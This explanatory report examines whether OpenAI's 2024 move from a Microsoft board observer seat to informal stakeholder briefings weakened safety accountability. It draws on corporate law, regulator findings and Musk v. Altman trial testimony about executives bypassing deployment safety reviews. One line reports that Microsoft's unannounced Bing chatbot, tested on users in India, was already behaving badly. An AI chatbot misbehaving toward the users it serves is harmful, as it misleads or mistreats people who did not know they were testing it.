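# Does moving AI lab oversight from formal boards to informal partner channels weaken safety accountability?

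## What are boards, observers and partner channels, and when is oversight accountable?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, are companies that train large AI models. Like any corporation, a lab has a board of directors, a small group with the legal power to run the company and to hire and dismiss its chief executive. Training models costs billions of dollars, and much of that money has come from a few large technology companies that also rent computing power to the labs. Microsoft alone had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission.

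Backers on that scale want to know what the lab is doing. They can find out in the boardroom or through a partner channel, meaning regular contact outside the boardroom between a lab and its investors or commercial partners. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI said it would instead brief partners and investors in regular "stakeholder meetings". Whether that weakened anyone's influence over the lab's safety decisions depends partly on how much influence the seat had given Microsoft.

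### Who sees, who speaks, who decides

A director can read the company's papers, question its managers and vote. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), a case about board observers, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit said that boards choose senior officers, control executive pay, delegate authority to managers, set high-level policy, decide on financing and supervise the company as a whole. The board acts as a body, so a lone director who thinks a model is unsafe can argue and dissent but still be outvoted.

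A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the board gives a particular job. It can make decisions within that job and take advice independent of management. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's account of a Delaware case, gives an example. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was running short of cash when two of its own lenders offered a rescue. The directors whom those lenders had placed on the board stood aside. Three independent directors then hired their own legal and financial advisers, opened the company's data to other possible funders, and approved the deal. OpenAI's nonprofit also has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to delay or halt a model's release.

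Board observers have no vote. They typically attend meetings, receive the board's materials and join the discussion, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2019). The NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), a template investors' rights agreement from the US venture capital trade association, entitles an observer to copies of the notices, minutes and other materials that directors get. But it has wide exceptions that let the company withhold papers or send the observer out of the room to protect trade secrets, legal privilege or its competitive position, or when the investor has a conflict of interest. An optional clause also lets the company exclude any competitor outright. If a lab's partner also builds rival models, these exceptions could keep its observer out of much of the discussion about a new model.

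Lawyers have a further reason to keep observers out. *Board Observers*, a guide from another firm, Stradley Ronon, warns that an outsider's presence may destroy the privilege that protects a board's talks with its attorneys, though courts have differed on this. A board dealing with a serious safety incident may well have its attorneys in the room.

An investor with contractual information rights receives the information listed in the contract. The NVCA template lists financial information: annual accounts within 180 days, quarterly accounts within 45, a count of the shares, and the approved budget. It does not list safety testing. A large investor may also inspect the books and discuss the company's affairs with its officers, but the company need not create any new document or hand over trade secrets. Investors with more leverage negotiate for more, sometimes in a side letter such as the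 NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020). A contract can also grant a say in decisions. MPower's lenders, for example, obtained consent rights over new shares, further debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

Big cloud companies are in a different position from ordinary venture investors. FTC staff studied three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) using orders that required the companies to respond. They found that the cloud partners held consultation and control rights "to varying degrees", along with access to the labs' intellectual property and performance data. Some terms allowed each side to place engineers inside the other's company. A partner with this access may know more about a model than some of the lab's directors do, even if no one from the partner attends board meetings.

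An investor with only informal access has no right to information about the lab, so its managers choose what to tell the investor. The investor can speak as bluntly as it likes, perhaps more bluntly than people would in a minuted meeting. It cannot make decisions for the lab, but the managers know that it decides how to use its own money, servers and products.

### Whom a director serves

Directors owe fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever nominated them. Whose interests count as the company's depends on its legal form. Cooley's lawyers explain that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of workers, customers or neighbours only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interest.

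A charity's directors owe their duty to its mission. OpenAI began as a charity, and in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), said that each director had to act for the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI. He said the principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two, and OpenAI turned its for-profit business into one in October 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. However, the subchapter states that directors owe the public no duty on account of its interest in that benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must together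 hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Courts also give PBC directors a lot of room. MPower was a PBC, and the rescue let its lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The conversion could have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed the case, holding that the usual duty to seek the best price in a sale of control does not bind a PBC's board. A decision by informed and disinterested directors stands unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The shareholders challenged only the search for cheaper financing and did not allege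 that the committee failed to inform itself about the other interests. Applied to an AI lab, the rule would protect directors who gave up revenue to delay a risky model as well as directors who studied the risk and released the model anyway.

### Why an observer is not a director

In *Obasi*, Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which controlled a maker of traditional medicines, offered 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each. Its offering document left out that the underlying business had defaulted on a loan. A bank auctioned off the assets, and the share price collapsed. Shareholders sued several parties, including two non-voting observers chosen by the investment bank that handled the sale. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes directors, and people "performing similar functions", liable for such omissions almost regardless of fault. The offering document had warned that the observers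 might significantly influence the board, and the trial judge thought they arguably had more influence than any single director, who could cast only one vote.

The appeals court disagreed, two to one, because the observers could not vote, were loyal to the investment bank rather than to Tibet's shareholders, and served terms that ended automatically, with no way for shareholders to vote them out. Judge Hardiman wrote for the majority that the possibility of swaying the board "is not a grant of power at all". He compared the observers to an outside investment analyst whose reputation might win a hearing from management but who is clearly not a board member. Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that the statute requires similar functions, not identical ones.

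The ruling settles only who is liable under Section 11, but lawyers who draft these deals generally accept the broader view that an observer normally owes the company no fiduciary duty. Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* gives this as the reason companies reserve the right to withhold papers. A contract can add a limited duty. Holloway's *Example Observer Agreement* requires the observer to act "in a fiduciary manner" with the information received. That duty protects the company's secrets, but it does not oblige the observer to speak up about a danger, and it discourages the observer from mentioning one outside the company.

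Competition law may treat a board observer as a director. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. When Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the lab and Microsoft, the Department of Justice and FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) urged the court to accept that an observer "may be" a director for this purpose in certain circumstances. This was the agencies' argument, not a ruling, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had similar worries. At a hearing reported by Fortune (2025), she doubted that Microsoft's observer had listened to the board and told nobody, asking "What would the point be for her to sit there". Reporting back to a competitor creates an antitrust problem, but an observer who reports nothing is of little use as an outside check on safety.

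### Five tests of accountable oversight

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than common usage, in which the word can cover almost any kind of good behaviour. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the actor can also be an AI lab, and the forum can be a board, a regulator or a partner.

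Informal arrangements can count as accountability. Bovens allows the obligation to explain oneself to be informal, as with a briefing or press conference, and the consequences to be as mild as bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it. Bovens excludes disclosure to no specific audience, which is transparency, and gathering stakeholders' views before a decision, which is consultation. Whether a stakeholder meeting counts therefore depends on whether the lab has to attend and explain itself, and whether it can face consequences afterwards.

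For a lab's safety decisions, the definition can be turned into five tests:

1. Does the overseer receive the information, including the bad news?
2. Is there a known standard, such as a published level of risk above which the lab has promised not to release a model?
3. Must the lab answer the overseer's questions, or may it decline?
4. Can the overseer impose a consequence, or bring one about through somebody else?
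5. Can an outsider check afterwards what the overseer heard and did?

The known standard and the outside check go beyond Bovens's own list. The standard is fairly easy to justify, since without one a lab can choose its criteria after the event. Olsen, quoted in the Cambridge chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of accountability, and Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed rules. The outside check is more open to dispute, because two parties can hold each other to account in private, as many businesses do. The reason to ask for it here is that an unsafe model may hurt people who aren't on the board, have no contract with the lab and aren't invited to its briefings. They can't judge whether the oversight worked unless some record of it survives.

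Boards do not automatically pass all five. A board with a clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive can still fail on information if managers withhold it.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Oversight can be formal without being public, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a lab hires an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor works through a fixed list of safety controls, and the board minutes the findings. The public sees none of this, but the audit still has a standard, a duty to answer and a record that a court or regulator might later obtain. An executive who takes unscripted questions at a press conference, by contrast, is being informal in public. When a channel moves out of the boardroom, it matters a good deal whether it becomes less formal, less public or both.

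Influence is also different from accountability. A cloud partner might persuade a lab over dinner to postpone a launch, quite possibly for the good, but the lab did not have to justify its original plan and could have ignored the advice. The next month, the same partner might press for an earlier launch because its own product depends on the model. Bovens makes a related distinction between accountability and control, since an order or a financial incentive can direct what an organisation does without requiring it to explain itself.

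It also matters whose interests the oversight protects. Suppose an investor learns in a briefing that a new model gives real help to computer criminals, and responds by negotiating an indemnity against lawsuits. The oversight has worked well for the investor, but the public is as exposed as before. The two interests sometimes coincide, because a disaster would also ruin the investment, but an investor can sell its stake or insure against a loss in ways that bystanders can't.

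### The question

In July 2024, private briefings replaced one investor's observer seat on OpenAI's board, which had given it access to meetings and board papers. The board kept its votes, its duties and its power over the chief executive. The narrow question is therefore whether the change made it harder for anyone to hold OpenAI to account for safety. At most, it could have removed the observer's good view of the board and voice in its discussions, since an observer had no power to decide.

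A stronger concern is that partner contact might replace the work of a board, either because directors rely on it instead of making their own enquiries or because the lab's dependence on a partner's money and servers settles matters the board should have voted on. People with no fiduciary duty to the lab or its mission would then in effect be making its safety decisions, without a recorded vote. In both cases, the fair comparison is with boards as they have worked in practice, including the times when directors learned too little or too late.

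## Why did Microsoft leave OpenAI's boardroom, and what replaced its seat?

Microsoft never appointed a director to OpenAI's board, although it had the right to for several years. This history comes from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether Microsoft had taken control of the lab.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and invested again in March 2021. The agreements from both years allowed it to appoint a director to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the business. In January 2023 it invested another $10 billion under new agreements that gave it no right to appoint a director. Its votes in the for-profit company mostly covered the usual protections for a financial investor. The CMA doesn't explain why Microsoft lost the right to appoint a director.

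FTC staff noted that one person had served on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Hoffman was not Microsoft's appointee and owed OpenAI's nonprofit the same duty as any other director. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, Microsoft had neither a director nor an observer on it and learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

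Microsoft then pushed for a seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, and in December 2023 it obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI’s reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings*, described the seat as a way to avoid more nasty surprises. That differs from checking whether OpenAI's models were safe, though an observer would probably have heard about any safety dispute serious enough to split the board again.

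### The letter and the new meetings

On 9 July 2024 Microsoft told OpenAI by letter that it was giving up the seat immediately. It wrote that it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, but had since seen "significant progress", was "confident in the company's direction" and no longer thought the role necessary. It added that the seat had given it insight into the board's activities "without compromising its independence".

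It isn't clear whose idea it was for Microsoft to leave OpenAI's boardroom. Axios pointed out that Microsoft was confirming a decision, which suggests that the two companies had already discussed it. Microsoft also thanked OpenAI's leadership and board for their support. The CMA wrote in one passage that Microsoft's right "was then relinquished" and in another that it "was removed".

Apple's plans changed at the same time. It had agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices, and Bloomberg had reported that Apple executive Phil Schiller would become a board observer too. OpenAI now said it would have no observers.

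In place of the board roles, OpenAI promised what it called a new approach to "informing and engaging" partners such as Microsoft and Apple and investors such as the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. It said it would hold regular stakeholder meetings to share progress on its mission and "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security", according to *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024).

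Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI had hired a month earlier as its first chief financial officer, was in charge of the meetings, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. OpenAI described her job as leading a finance team that would keep research funded and help the company grow with its customer base. Choosing a finance chief makes the meetings look more like investor relations. A lab that wanted its partners to examine its safety testing would more naturally have put a safety or security executive in charge, although Friar could still bring safety researchers to a meeting.

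OpenAI's statement gave no agenda and no timetable beyond the word "regular". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an agenda, attendance list or record of any meeting since. When FTC staff described the new arrangement in January 2025, they relied on the same press statement and a company spokesperson's remark that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. The meetings may therefore have included detailed discussions of dangerous capabilities, or they may have been short presentations about revenue. The announcement addresses only the first of the five tests of accountable oversight, since OpenAI promised to share information but did not commit to a standard, to answering questions, to any consequence or to keeping minutes.

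Still, OpenAI named four companies that it would now brief, whereas only Microsoft had had a board observer. Thrive and Khosla may therefore have gained more access than before. However, Microsoft and Apple compete with each other, so OpenAI would have had good reason to say less if both were in the room. It did not say whether it would brief them together or separately.

Microsoft also had other ways to learn about OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI provided for regular contact between senior decision-makers, and internal documents showed that this contact took place. Microsoft kept these arrangements, which were separate from its observer seat, when it left. But it could no longer see what papers the directors received, what questions they asked or whether they disagreed with OpenAI's managers. An investor who hears only from managers has more trouble telling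 whether the board is doing its job.

### Confidence or competition law?

Several competition authorities were examining the partnership when Microsoft left. The CMA had opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, because it suspected that Microsoft's role in the crisis might show it had gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. The European Commission had dropped a merger inquiry after accepting that Microsoft had not taken control, but it had begun a wider review of AI partnerships and planned to question Microsoft's rivals about the deal's exclusive terms. In the United States, the FTC had ordered Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 to hand over information about their relationship, and the companies it was studying were still supplying information that September.

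American law posed a more specific problem because section 8 of the Clayton Act bars competitors from sharing a director. The concern is that a shared director could help them coordinate their plans or learn each other's secrets. The ban does not mention observers, but if observers never counted, a company could avoid it by changing its representative's title. The Justice Department and the FTC argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit that observers may count. They made that argument in January 2025, six months after Microsoft left, so it can't have caused the departure, but it does show that the legal risk was real.

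That risk had also grown while Microsoft's observer was attending OpenAI's board meetings, because Section 8 applies only to competitors and Microsoft was becoming more of one. It had depended on OpenAI for its best models, but it already had some language models of its own and was building a team to develop more. In March 2024, it acquired some of the assets of Inflection AI, a rival developer, and hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff.

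No public document shows that Microsoft left for these reasons, and its own explanation is plausible, though perhaps incomplete. By July 2024 OpenAI had returned Altman to the board and announced four more independent directors, besides the new chair, Bret Taylor, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft had wanted the seat because the old board had surprised it, and a larger, more conventional board was less likely to surprise it again.

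Competition law explains fairly well why Apple changed its plan and why OpenAI stopped having observers altogether, whereas confidence in the board explains neither. Apple had not yet attended a meeting, so it couldn't have concluded from experience that the observer role was unnecessary.

A simpler concern about how boards work also supports Microsoft's departure. *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a reader who had chaired the board of a listed company. The reader doubted that directors could have "candid, serious and confidential discussions" with customers or large shareholders listening, and thought it better to meet customers separately on a defined topic. This is a good argument, and it applies to safety as well. A director who suspects that a launch is going ahead too early may not want to say so in front of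 a company whose products depend on that launch.

Leaving the boardroom helped Microsoft slightly with at least one regulator. When the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, it listed the end of the observer right among the recent events that showed the limits of Microsoft's influence, but it gave more weight to OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing power. In the United States, the FTC planned to keep examining the relationship, according to an unnamed source in a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami.

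Microsoft most likely left because it needed the seat less than it had in December 2023 and keeping it had become more awkward. Safety seems to have played little part in the decision to leave or in the choice of stakeholder meetings as a replacement. If the companies mainly wanted to show regulators that they were independent of each other, they had little reason to design meetings that would let Microsoft check OpenAI's safety work.

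### What Microsoft still holds by contract

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI remained partly formal. In October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new company, worth around $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The announcement does not mention a Microsoft director or observer.

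Even so, Microsoft's stake should give it a legal power that its observer never had. The stake is far above the 2% threshold for suing a PBC's directors, so Microsoft could in principle go to court if they ignored the mission, although the MPower ruling suggests it would struggle to win. Microsoft may also have little reason to sue, because its interest in OpenAI is largely commercial.

The October agreement had one term that was openly about safety. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what these guardrails were, who would set them or what would happen if either company ignored them. The phrase may be more enforceable than anything said in a briefing because it is written into a contract, but it is too vague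 for anyone outside the two companies to use as a standard.

The agreement also created an independent panel of experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and some of Microsoft's rights had depended on it since 2019. Willison (2026) explained in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needed a more concrete definition. According to a 2024 report by The Information, the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

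Under the October terms, the panel's verdict would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise would have lasted until 2030. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the cloud, until AGI arrived. As late as February 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged.

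Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI did not mention the panel or the safety guardrails in the announcement.

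Willison and The Verge both inferred from the words about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead. Most of this follows from the new terms, because a finding of AGI can no longer stop the payments and there is no exclusive licence left for it to end. The possible exception is Microsoft's access to research methods, which the April announcement doesn't cover. If the October terms still apply there, the panel could have something to decide. Otherwise it has no obvious purpose and may no longer exist.

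Losing the panel would matter less for safety than its name suggests. Its job was to settle a commercial question between two companies, and if the financial definition still applied, its experts would have been judging how much money a system could make. They had no announced power to delay a release. But they would have judged a claim about how far OpenAI's technology had advanced while being independent of both companies, and neither the observer seat nor the stakeholder meetings provided that kind of independent review.

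### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic's two largest partners, Google and Amazon, have had consultation rights. In its inquiry into Google's investment, the CMA listed non-voting shares, loans that could convert into more non-voting shares, and agreements on computing power and distribution, but no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. Google did have the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to advise and address Anthropic about them. The CMA found that Amazon had similar consultation rights, as well as a right to hear first about any possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer.

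A right to be consulted is firmer than an invitation to a stakeholder meeting, because a partner can complain of a breach of contract if the lab doesn't consult it. But it is unclear from the public versions of the CMA's documents whether a dangerous capability or a failed safety test would count as a significant business issue. The right also doesn't include a veto. Computer Weekly reported that the CMA decided Google did not have material influence over Anthropic (the ability to affect its policy without determining it). The CMA had concluded that Microsoft did have such influence over OpenAI.

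Some of Google's rights were in a private side letter, first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Partners can therefore hold formal rights for a long time without outsiders knowing. Anyone comparing labs by their published board lists would miss these rights.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but none of their shares carried a vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic's seven co-founders kept control through a single special share. Yet Anthropic had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it used all the computing power. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google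 and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these three partners were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, with conflicts of interest that were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Some of the money also came with conditions. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the contracts Anthropic published with its October filing allowed Google to make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets and tied some of Amazon's funding to computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, as securities rules allow for private information that a company considers immaterial. These terms give a lab a financial reason to grow quickly. A lab that held back a risky model might miss its revenue target and lose funding, so a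 partner with no vote could still discourage caution without ever discussing safety.

Microsoft's observer seat would be harder to revive now that the company has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic while building models that compete with theirs. It joined Nvidia, Google and several other chip companies in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the time of the listing. A Microsoft observer in either boardroom would raise the same antitrust question as in 2024, with a second rival's secrets now at risk.

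Less is known about the rights of OpenAI's recent backers. In October 2024, three months after Microsoft gave up its observer seat, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. Unlike Anthropic's public filing, that submission did not let outsiders read the contracts between the lab and its investors.

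## How well have formal boards overseen safety at AI labs?

Microsoft lost its ability to observe OpenAI's board, and how much that matters for safety depends partly on what the board itself knew. Despite their formal powers and duties, the outside directors missed several important events in 2022 and 2023.

Much of the evidence comes from the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by abandoning the charity's mission. Former directors and executives testified, some in recorded depositions, about how OpenAI had handled safety. That April, The New Yorker had published an investigation of many of the same events.

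### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things", she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Altman and Brockman were directors, so the directors left out were those who didn't work at OpenAI. The company had called ChatGPT a research preview, and its managers may not have thought it needed the board's attention. But the outside directors had no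 chance to ask how OpenAI had tested it.

That winter, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model, which it had not yet released. The committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner discovered this by asking for the documentation, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). Altman may have made a mistake or misled the board, but either way, a director's access to documents exposed the discrepancy. OpenAI could have refused the same request from an investor at a briefing.

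The board also spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety specialist to add, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, according to TBPN Digest. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had believed OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. But the directors relied on Altman for information and came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

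In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". By the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to disband her team and another safety team, Superalignment. Campbell also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had an inferior approach to safety compared with OpenAI, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms.

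Altman denied deceiving the directors. He testified that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" and that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that he also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, so the court did not decide whether Altman had misled his board. Musk said he would appeal.

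Many of Altman's critics had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him, while Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker drew on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. But several people with different interests agree that the outside directors learned important things late, and Altman's reply mostly addressed his intentions. The board seems to have been poorly informed, whatever the reason.

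### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The committee Altman had cited was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models before release. Microsoft (2023) called it "our joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board" in a submission to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, although reporters have often described it as OpenAI's own. The companies had set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Microsoft added that they had reviewed GPT-4 this way, using Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of deploying models. Microsoft had an obvious interest in making the process sound thorough but less reason to invent its own membership, so the DSB was very probably a joint body.

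That makes the DSB a partner channel with some features of a formal committee. It had agreed thresholds, a set job to do before a release, and paperwork that a director could check. The stakeholder meetings that OpenAI announced in 2024 had none of these features, at least in public. However, the quality of the DSB's reviews is less clear. Toner testified that nobody had a clear-cut way to test models for safety and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live trial notes by Lopatto, a reporter for The Verge.

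In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India without the DSB's approval, months before the Western launch. The users did not know that the model behind it was GPT-4. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, reported evidence that the chatbot was already behaving badly there.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an account of the New Yorker investigation, reports that people at OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both claims could be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and Microsoft then went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders.

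It is less clear when Altman found out. He and Brockman did not mention the breach at a later six-hour board meeting, according to TBPN Digest. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting, and TBPN Digest describes an outside director learning of it in a hallway conversation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists the test among the things Altman "failed to tell" the board, which implies that he knew. But no public source gives the date he learned of it, and he could not have reported it before then. Jacob Hilton, a researcher then at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

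Outsiders waited longer to learn that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* pointed out in February 2023 that the company had not at first revealed the tests. A Microsoft spokesperson later told The New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, and the company then reversed itself. The reversal came no later than 2024, when Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, described it in a letter to Altman and attributed it to a former OpenAI employee who had spoken out. Madhyamam wrongly dates it to April 2026, after the New Yorker article.

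Microsoft knew more about the breach than OpenAI's directors did, because Microsoft had committed it. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at the time, but nothing public suggests that he knew about it. Closer contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's directors would have helped only if someone at Microsoft had been willing to report the company. The DSB apparently had no way to make Microsoft follow its rule.

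Microsoft may find it harder to do the same thing today. Altman testified that Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's research only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI holds something back for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either".

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A separate dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* and Futurism's *Under Oath* both reported that she said this was false. Murati now runs a rival lab, but she was speaking under oath about something she had dealt with herself.

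According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, she then contacted OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made sure the DSB reviewed the model anyway. TokenFeed is a weak source because it is an automated digest of other outlets' news. If its account is right, Altman gave a false reason for skipping the review, but the review still took place.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a more serious version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of a board's duties is reasonable, but his answer is not evidence about what happened because he had no first-hand knowledge. Musk's side was also paying him $1,500 an hour.

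Press accounts have conflated the two episodes. Microsoft ran the Indian test in 2022 with the original GPT-4, but in the story carried by Sarkari Forms, Altman wrongly says that GPT-4 Turbo needs no review "before its launch in India". The difference matters because the two breakdowns have different remedies. OpenAI would have needed some leverage over Microsoft to prevent the Indian test. With GPT-4 Turbo, the safeguard was an executive who checked what her boss had told her, and no director seems to have been involved until later.

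### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's nonprofit now has clearer powers over safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", has reviewed the agreements clause by clause.

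The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. The SSC is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in this area, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release. The PBC's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. This is stricter than Delaware law, which ordinarily requires a PBC's directors to balance its mission with other interests.

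OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the offices of the attorneys general, who may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But OpenAI has not published the contract behind the SSC's approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". These presumably include releasing a model, but might not include running a dangerous test inside the company.

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined the board in August 2024. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions and requests for more data before a final review had caused delays many other times. He said he had met no pushback and that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He also said that about 200 people there worked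 on safety.

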